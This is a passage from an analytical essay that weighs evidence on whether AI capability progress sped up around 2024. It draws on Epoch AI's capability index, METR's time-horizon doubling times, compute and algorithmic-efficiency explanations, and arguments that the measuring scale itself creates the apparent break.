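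The later analysis uses data from September 2026. Epoch AI sorts the models into two groups, rather than searching for a break date, and fits a straight line to the record-setters in each. The reasoning group contains every model released after OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, plus seven earlier models that Epoch AI lists by name, such as o1. All other models, including GPT-4.5, count as non-reasoning. The line rises by 6 points a year for the ten non-reasoning records and by 14 for the 13 reasoning records.

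For about five months, developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the two kinds can be compared without relying on a fitted trend. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, a difference equal to about a year of progress on the non-reasoning trend line. OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4.5 scored five points less than its reasoning model o1, which was released two months earlier. These pairs are good evidence for a jump, but they can't show whether progress was faster afterwards.

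Some of the speed-up happened among models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning. The record score for these models rose by only about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but over the next eight months it rose from 130.0 to 137.6, or about 11 points a year. This fits the view that progress sped up in 2024, but it suggests that reasoning was only part of what changed. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 report, developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, and the labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" don't separate these changes cleanly.

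By mid-2026, the frontier was far above the older trends. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adding 8.3 points a year, the faster of Epoch AI's two estimates of the old pace, gives 146. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, two to three years ahead of those projections. The lead built up over many releases, as one would expect from a steeper slope.

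### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report fitted eight curves to four measures of capability to compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, which Epoch's first analysis hadn't done.

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. For the third, Epoch AI combined results from several mathematics tests, ranging from school competition problems to FrontierMath, a set written by research mathematicians. It used the same kind of S-shaped curve as for the ECI but estimated a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI adjusted those scores for guessing and for questions on which even an ideal answer can't reach 100%. For example, if guessing scores 20% and the ceiling is 80%, a raw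 score of 50% becomes (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or one half.

Here are the eight curves, where y is the capability score and t is the time since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet, chosen by BIC | Changes at most once |
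| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon. A single line therefore means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

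Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores, using the expanding windows from the previous section. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Besides the main six-month test, Epoch AI measured the error on the next release and over the following 3, 9 and 12 months.

It also prepared each series in four ways, to check whether the result came from the selection or spacing of the models:

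- The first version kept only models that set a record on release.
- The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so one inflated score could not shut out the models that followed it.
- The third carried the best score forward to every day until a new record replaced it.
- The fourth drew a straight line between successive records and read off a value for each day.

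All four versions led to the same broad conclusions. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split predicted best across these three measures. It implied a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models.

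This is stronger evidence than the first analysis provided, because the split had to predict better than six curves that could also speed up. However, the three measures aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and a few strong releases can raise all of them at once. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose its candidate curves. Testing predictions on later data guards against slopes that fit only the past, but it can't remove the advantage of knowing where to split the data. The earliest windows for the ECI and time horizons contain no reasoning models, so the split could improve predictions only in the later ones.

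Epoch AI concedes that several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split on individual measures, so it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice between them matters a lot for forecasts, because the split implies that the ECI will keep rising at a constant pace until something else changes, whereas an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that each year will bring more progress than the last.

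The September 2026 scores favour a constant pace. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All 13 reasoning records are within about 2.2 points of the fitted line. Smooth acceleration should have made the second period faster, unless it was too slight to show up in under two years. But most of these models were already out when Epoch AI wrote its April report, so their scores are only partly a new test.

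### The measure that did not speed up

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. First, the benchmark tests models under unusually tight limits, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. Second, WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

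If the first explanation is right, progress accelerated mainly on the kinds of task that developers trained for, which narrows the case for a speed-up. If the second is right, the WeirdML result is nearly uninformative. Testing more older models on WeirdML would help to decide between them. If the single line still predicted best with two or three years of earlier scores included, a lack of data would no longer be a good explanation for the result.

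### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons make the same view more concrete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks. The 50% horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time, grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

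Kwa and colleagues' paper already contained hints of faster growth. The time horizon of o3 was well above the long-run trend, and chance would not easily explain the gap (p = 0.006). Among models from 2024 alone, the horizon doubled every 143 days. Kwa and colleagues also measured the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with human estimates of how long each would take. The doubling time on that set was only about 70 days, but the estimators seem to have underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would exaggerate growth. The researchers had low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models.

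METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January, after adding longer tasks and correcting or removing faulty ones. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

For models from 2023 onwards, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days. It gives none for the other two rows, but its older estimate for 2019 onwards, made with the earlier set of tasks, was also 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. The rows share their most recent models, so they aren't independent evidence. But the estimates get steadily shorter as the starting year gets later, whereas a constant doubling time would produce roughly the same estimate from any starting year.

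The 89-day figure probably overstates the lasting pace. The jump when reasoning models arrived makes a single line fitted from 2024 steeper. By METR's older estimates, a GPT-4o version from November 2024 had a horizon of 9 minutes, and o1 reached 39 minutes a month later. Comparing only reasoning models excludes that jump. By the January estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. It therefore doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run rate.

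The jump may be smaller than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4o to o1 falls within that flat range. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 lies entirely above it, so the flat range can't explain why horizons kept doubling so quickly in 2025.

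Another check comes from a January 2026 forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March, METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

The measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with both the long-run trend and the trend since 2024. The model came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Over that time, the long-run trend would have raised the horizon from 5.3 hours to about 6.9, and the trend since 2024 would have raised it to about 9.4. Both figures are inside the new model's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the model succeeded at most of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to show the limit of its ability.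 METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

### Whether the doubling time is an artefact of the human timings

METR's horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks, and those times are uncertain. The original method treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, even though some averages come from very few people, and it disregards failed attempts. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included.

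Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time were overstated by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be too, and the number of doublings between two models would stay the same. The correction for failed attempts is not quite uniform, but the difference between 28% and 47% is only a fifth of a doubling.

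An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and that METR's public data can't rule out. Strong workers finish sooner, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and growth would be faster than it appears, which would strengthen the case for a speed-up.

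### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. It supplements the time horizon with a separately modelled index called the MCI, and includes diagnostics for the horizon and robustness checks. The second half of the title describes capabilities that "are getting harder to measure", a problem already clear from the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

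METR again rated tasks by how long they take people, but added some that would take far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. That is close to METR's January estimate for models since 2023, but the figure in the 2025 paper was seven months.

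The case for a 2024 speed-up predicts that growth will stay exponential, with a doubling time near its recent value. If the doubling time returned to seven months, that would suggest the fast period was temporary. A further fall in the doubling time would favour the curves in which progress keeps accelerating.

### How general the speed-up is

Epoch AI acknowledges that the measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have tried to improve models in these fields, and computers can check the answers, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easy checks.

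Some evidence suggests that progress extends to less tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differ widely. Neither result tests whether the rate of improvement changed in 2024, since exponential growth can continue for years at the same rate.

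The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that ability is uneven, but a low score in 2026 could follow either fast or slow recent progress. To find out whether judgement also improved faster after 2024, someone would have to give the same tasks to models from 2023 and 2024.

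## The case that growing compute explains the speed-up

Capability can start rising faster even if a given increase in compute adds no more capability than before. ECI scores are roughly linear in the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If developers began scaling up compute faster in 2024, scores would rise faster over time without any change in this relationship. The faster progress would last only as long as compute kept growing at the new rate.

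### The compute-adjusted residual

The argument amounts to a regression with compute in place of time:

C = a + s log₁₀F + r

As before, C is capability, here in ECI points, and F is training compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds s points, and the compute-adjusted residual r is the part of the score that compute doesn't predict. A true break would have to appear as a jump or a bend in r.

The assumption most favorable to the compute view is that compute produced all the progress before reasoning models. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year while the record for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Since log₁₀5 is about 0.70, the gain per tenfold increase in compute, s, is 6 ÷ 0.70, or about 8.6 points. For the same relationship to produce the later pace of 14 points a year, compute would have to grow by 14 ÷ 8.6 = 1.63 factors of ten a year, or about 43-fold.

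More generally, the required growth factor is the old growth factor raised to the power of the slope ratio, which here gives 5^(14/6). Because the ratio is an exponent, small differences in it change the required growth factor a lot. The table uses Epoch AI's first estimate of the ratio (1.85), the two ends of its 90% interval, and the ratio from the September 2026 trends (2.33).

| Slope ratio | Growth needed if compute had grown 4-fold a year | Growth needed if compute had grown 5-fold a year |
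|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 1.85 | 13-fold | 20-fold |
| 2.33 | 25-fold | 43-fold |
| 3.1 | 74-fold | 147-fold |

The Llama estimate from Ho and colleagues also provides a check on s from outside the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which fix the public ECI scale, are 0.84 units apart on the scale in their paper and 20 points apart on the public one. The slope Ho and colleagues estimate converts to about 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to 8.6. But at that slope, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 6.4 points a year, slightly more than the non-reasoning record gained. That would mean algorithms contributed nothing in those two years, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the period before reasoning models was unusually slow.

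*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) regresses the ECI on the logarithm of compute across models and gets a much steeper slope, about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, fivefold growth would have added 10.5 points a year, so the residual must have fallen by 4.5 points a year before 2024, as if algorithms had been getting worse. More likely, newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the regression attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to compute. Even at this slope, compute alone could explain the extra 8 points a year only if its growth had risen from fivefold to about 17-fold a year.

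### How fast compute has grown

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Both rates are far below 43. The researchers warn that data on models' training compute have been scarce since 2024, the period in dispute.

A laboratory can make its training runs grow faster than its supply of chips by cutting back on other uses. OpenAI had a lot of room to do this, because in 2024 only about 10% of its research compute went into final training runs, the ones that produce released models, and most of the rest went into experiments. If its research compute then grew 3.3-fold a year for two years, and by the end all of it went into final runs, those runs would be 109 times larger. Over the same two years, growth of 43-fold a year would make them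 about 1,800 times larger, and even 20-fold a year would make them 400 times larger.

The compute explanation works only near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Eightfold annual growth comes to about 66-fold over two years, which OpenAI could have reached by putting 60% of its research compute into final runs. There is little sign of such a shift elsewhere, since Cunningham and colleagues cite similarly small shares for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models. Total training compute therefore probably can't explain a doubling of the slope, though it could explain part of one.

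Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at problems, is a better candidate. Developers used comparatively little compute for it before reasoning models, and a small amount can grow 43-fold without requiring many more chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that another use of compute that started small, internal coding inference, had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. Internal coding inference helps staff build later models and doesn't directly raise an existing model's score, but compute for reinforcement learning could have grown in a similar way.

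The difficulty is that an hour of compute spent on reinforcement learning need not have the same effect as an hour spent on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The regression then needs two terms:

C = a + s₁ log₁₀(pretraining compute) + s₂ log₁₀(reinforcement-learning compute) + r

If pretraining still supplies 6 points a year, reinforcement learning has to supply the other 8. Its compute could grow tenfold a year with s₂ = 8, or a hundredfold a year with s₂ = 4. Almost any growth rate fits if the analyst can choose s₂ afterwards. Scaling laws, which relate performance to compute, could determine s₂, but Cunningham and colleagues note that those for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

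### Longer answers and the cost of a task

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with substantially higher inference costs. On the generous slope, that is a jump of 8.6 points. This size is plausible, since the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 was 6.6 points. But by June 2026 the record was about 18 points above the extended non-reasoning trend. A single jump covers a little under half of that gap, and the rest has to come from faster growth afterwards.

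Inference compute could supply some of this growth if models kept using more of it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a rough exchange rate from earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute. One ECI point corresponds to about 16 to 35% more inference, so a tenfold increase adds roughly 8 to 15 points. To add 8 points a year, inference per task would have to grow by an extra factor of 3 to 11 each year, which is much less demanding than 43-fold growth in training compute. However, the exchange rate combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and the researchers describe it as out of date.

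The cost of a task seems like an obvious way to check, but prices are a poor guide to compute. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares what several models cost per task on the company's own index of intelligence:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, with launch discount | 53 | $1.99 | 62,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, standard price | 53 | $3.98 | 62,000 |
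| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 |

Argon used more than twice as many tokens (words or fragments of words) as GPT-6 Astra to reach the same score, yet it cost less during the promotion. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower and cost about 74 cents. A discount can halve the price of a task without changing how much compute it uses, and a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model.

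These prices also come from a single month, but the argument is about growth over two years. If inference compute per task had grown 3- to 11-fold a year at a constant price per operation, a task that cost $3.26 in September 2026 would have cost between 3 and 30 cents in September 2024. Analysts could test this by running the same tasks on each record-setting model since 2024 and estimating how many operations each one used. A rise in price alone wouldn't show how much compute had grown, because chips have become cheaper to use and developers have changed their margins.

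### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of that efficiency gain, about threefold a year for pretraining. Estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Most of these estimates are what remains after researchers subtract the expected effect of extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual in economics, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

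Steady algorithmic progress makes it harder to attribute the speed-up to compute, because it leaves less of the earlier trend for compute to explain. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the earlier pace of 6 points a year comes to only 5.1 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a pace of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow 555-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, actual compute would have to grow 185-fold. If compute kept growing fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 111-fold a year, over ten times the highest of these estimates.

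That calculation assumes that algorithms improve independently of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues give good reasons to doubt it. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the innovations responsible. They removed one modern component at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. For most components, the compute needed less than doubled. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with estimates from other research for innovations they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

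They found the missing gains when they varied the scale. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they put the advantage of early Transformers over LSTMs at 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

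*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion about scale. In its fits to published results, changes in how steeply performance improves with compute or data contributed very little, so its main model left them out. Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly by training the competing architectures themselves, but their estimates rely on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in their scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and they projected the results to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. When they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gains, but the 352-fold figure could be far off.

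Scale dependence can make growth in compute look like a stream of new ideas. Suppose a new architecture's efficiency advantage grows with the fifth root of compute. If a laboratory adopts it once and then multiplies its training compute by five every year, the advantage over the old architecture will grow by 38% a year, because 5^0.2 = 1.38, even if nobody has another idea. Gundlach and colleagues found this effect in a series of ever larger Transformers with one further innovation. Efficiency grew by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but didn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

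Scale dependence means that some of the gains analysts credit to algorithms belong with compute. The required growth in compute therefore falls from 185-fold towards 43-fold. It can't fall further on the same assumptions, because the 43-fold figure is already calculated as if compute produced all the earlier progress. This makes the compute explanation more coherent, but the required growth still doesn't match the actual growth.

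It also suggests that one value of s may not suit every training method. If reasoning training turns extra compute into capability more efficiently at large scale, s could have risen in 2024. If s were 20, compute growing at a steady fivefold a year would produce 14 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues can't tell whether s rose, because they cover innovations only up to 2023 and exclude reinforcement learning.

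Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how closely algorithms and compute may depend on each other. In their example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so if compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed T². They also point out that the historical pattern might reflect incentives, because developers with rapidly growing budgets had reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and might have found different ones if compute had been scarce.

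### DeepMind's capability index

Google DeepMind has applied a similar explanation to its own models. In section 3.4.2 of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI now automates some parts of the work. DeepMind's internal General Capability Index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). DeepMind attributed the difference to more compute and organisational investment.

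This is what the compute view predicts for a developer whose compute grows steadily and then increases sharply for one model. But the attribution depends on the quality of the figures behind it. If outsiders had the training compute of Argon and its predecessors, they could calculate whether Argon's residual was unusual. DeepMind's explanation also includes organisational investment, which is a separate input from compute. A steady trend is evidence against a break in 2024 only if the index covers enough models from before that year.

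Argon looks less exceptional next to other companies' models. Mantell and Stewart report in the 23 October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 166 on the public ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend for record-setting reasoning models was also at about 166 when Argon came out at the end of September. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in over seven months, so a score above DeepMind's own trend may just mean that the company caught up. More compute is a natural explanation for catching up, but it doesn't explain why the industry's frontier had begun to rise faster.

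### When growth should slow

The clearest way to test the compute view against rival explanations is to wait until reinforcement learning uses a large share of a laboratory's compute. The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute only while its share is rising, and that share can't exceed 100%. The table shows when a laboratory would reach this limit if its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

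| Share of compute used for reinforcement learning in September 2024 | Limit if it grows 43-fold a year | Limit if it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Mid-2027 | Late 2030 |
| 1% | Mid-2026 | Late 2028 |
| 10% | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |

These dates are late estimates. A laboratory also needs compute for pretraining, experiments and customers, so growth in reinforcement learning would have to slow well before it used all of the laboratory's compute. The dates also depend heavily on the starting shares, which are illustrative. A developer that began at 0.1% could sustain 43-fold growth for almost a year longer than one that began at 1%.

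Once this limit takes effect, progress should become slower than it was before reasoning models. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8.6 ECI points, compute growing 3.3-fold a year would add about 4.4 points a year, compared with 6 when training compute grew fivefold a year. Better algorithms or another underused source of compute could keep the pace higher. But if the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year for several years after reinforcement learning had stopped outgrowing total compute, that would be strong evidence against the compute explanation. Such a rise would match an extrapolation of the recent trend. It would also be compatible with AI's own research labour now driving progress, in which case progress could speed up even while compute growth slows.

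So far there is no clear slowdown. The record rose at almost the same rate from 2024 to 2025 as from 2025 to mid-2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of its predicted range in November. This makes the fastest combinations in the table unlikely, especially 43-fold growth from a starting share of 10%. It is much weaker evidence against tenfold growth from a small share, which could continue for years. A slowdown would support the compute view only if it coincided with a levelling-off in reinforcement-learning compute, since a shortage of good training problems could slow progress at the same time.

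### Whether a new use for compute is itself a break

Even if growth slowed on schedule, 2024 could arguably be called a discontinuity. Developers could have spent more on reinforcement learning before then, but they had no established method for turning that spending into large gains on general benchmarks. A new method that makes a previously minor kind of compute valuable changes the relationship between inputs and capability, which raises s or r in the regression. The break would disappear by definition if reinforcement-learning compute were counted as "the relevant input" only after it had started to work.

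An invented example shows why the credit is difficult to divide:

| | Old budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 130 | 139 |
| New method | 132 | 150 |

The larger budget alone adds 9 points and the new method alone adds 2, but together they add 20, so the remaining 9 points require both. The gain can be correctly divided in two ways, depending on which change is counted first. Counting the budget first attributes 9 points to compute and 11 to the method, while counting the method first attributes 2 points to the method and 18 to compute.

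The history Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct follows the same pattern. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the gains they could explain, but most of its value appeared only as compute budgets grew. Most people would still call the Transformer a breakthrough despite this dependence on compute. If reasoning training is similar, there was a real break in method in 2024, and rising compute determined how quickly the benefits arrived. In that case, the compute view is a better reason to expect the fast period to end than to deny that anything changed.

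A laboratory could measure the split between compute and recipe by filling in the table with real models. It would train one model with a pre-2024 recipe on a 2026 compute budget and another with a current recipe on a 2023 budget, then compare both with its existing models. The first would be expensive, but the second would cost a small fraction of a current training run and would show how much of the gain remains without the extra compute.

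## The case that the measuring scale produces the break

Explaining the speed-up by compute assumes that capability really did improve faster. Lewis (2026), who raised the possibility of a measurement artefact in *General capability*, argues that existing measures can't establish this because their units may vary in size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 90, but nobody has shown that ten points on the ECI are the same amount of improvement at 120 as at 150. If points are easier to gain higher up the scale, steady progress will look like a speed-up once the best models get there.

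### How rescaling can make or remove a bend

Suppose a score rises by 6 points a year for three years and then by 14 points a year. The last two rows show the same scores on different scales, which keep the models in the same order.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 |
| Each point above 130 counted as 6/14 of a point | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 | 136 | 142 | 148 |
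| Natural logarithm of (score − 100) | 2.48 | 2.89 | 3.18 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 4.06 | 4.28 |

Shrinking the points above 130 turns the bend into a straight line, and stretching them again would make steady progress appear to bend. Taking the logarithm also nearly equalises the average yearly gain, at 0.31 before year 3 and 0.29 afterwards. But a visible break remains, because the yearly gain falls to 0.22 in the third year and then rises to 0.38 in the fourth.

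Calculus explains the difference. If x = g(C) is the rescaled capability, then

dx/dt = g′(C) × dC/dt

C is the same just before and just after a bend, so g′(C) is also the same and cancels out of the slope ratio. A smooth change of scale therefore can't remove a sharp bend, and only a scale with a corner at the same score can. With 17 noisy points, though, an analyst can't tell a corner from a quick curve, so a scale that begins to stretch near that score would be enough to produce the apparent break. Critics of the 2024 break need to explain why the scale would stretch around the scores that the best models reached that year.

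Any such rescaling keeps the models in the same order, but it can shrink or remove a jump. If the gaps between four successive models are 2, 10 and 2 points, a scale that compresses only the middle gap fivefold makes all three equal. The middle gap stays the largest if the size of a unit varies by less than a factor of five across the four models' scores.

### The precedent of emergent abilities

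AI researchers have had a similar argument before. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks at which small language models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly did well, which they called emergent abilities. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced much of the suddenness. Many of the tasks gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. Here is the result for a ten-token answer:

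| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and the sharp rises became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsher metric.

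Wei replied that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for an answer of 37. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tracked models' test performance against how well they predicted text. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the researchers used smoother metrics. So a metric can create a break, but a break measured with a suspect metric may still have another cause.

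### Where the index gets its intervals

Under the ECI's logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a given benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis objects that this equivalence is a modelling convention, but doesn't think a different curve would make the speed-up disappear. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so the choice of curve has little effect overall.

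A more serious problem is that the fit uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. Chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks may not relate to general capability in the same way. If the shapes can differ freely, benchmark scores determine the order of capability levels but not the distances between them. The choice of scale could then put a sharp bend in the index near the scores of 2024.

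Lewis expects one there because people choose benchmarks in response to the models. A test that every model passes or every model fails is useless, so designers aim for tests that separate current models. From 2024 they released many new ones, mainly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes (α in the ECI formula) about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when the fit has no penalty to keep the slopes from spreading out.

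As a rough calculation, suppose the newer benchmarks are twice as steep as the older ones, so that each unit of capability changes a model's log-odds of success by 2 instead of 1. If that penalty led the fit to set their slope at 1.5, each unit would be measured as 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 units. Steady progress would then appear to speed up by a factor of 1.33, well short of Epoch AI's first estimate of 1.85.

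Like the penalty, a changing mix of benchmarks could distort the index. If newer benchmarks mostly test reasoning, the index has gradually come to measure reasoning more, and models that are unusually good at reasoning will rise quickly. Lewis concedes that this might be appropriate, because more advanced work may depend more on reasoning.

Comparing developers helps separate these explanations. A corner in the scale would be at a fixed score, so every developer's trend should bend at that score. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still receives new entries, points out that OpenAI's trend on the ECI steepened in 2024 but Anthropic's only in late 2025. Yet Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in mid-2024, so both companies were passing through similar scores then. nostalgebraist uses the comparison to discuss what caused the two bends, but it is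 also good evidence against a fixed corner. It is weaker evidence against a tilt towards reasoning, which would have favoured OpenAI first because OpenAI released reasoning models first. If there was such a tilt, the models did change, and the choice of benchmarks exaggerated the change.

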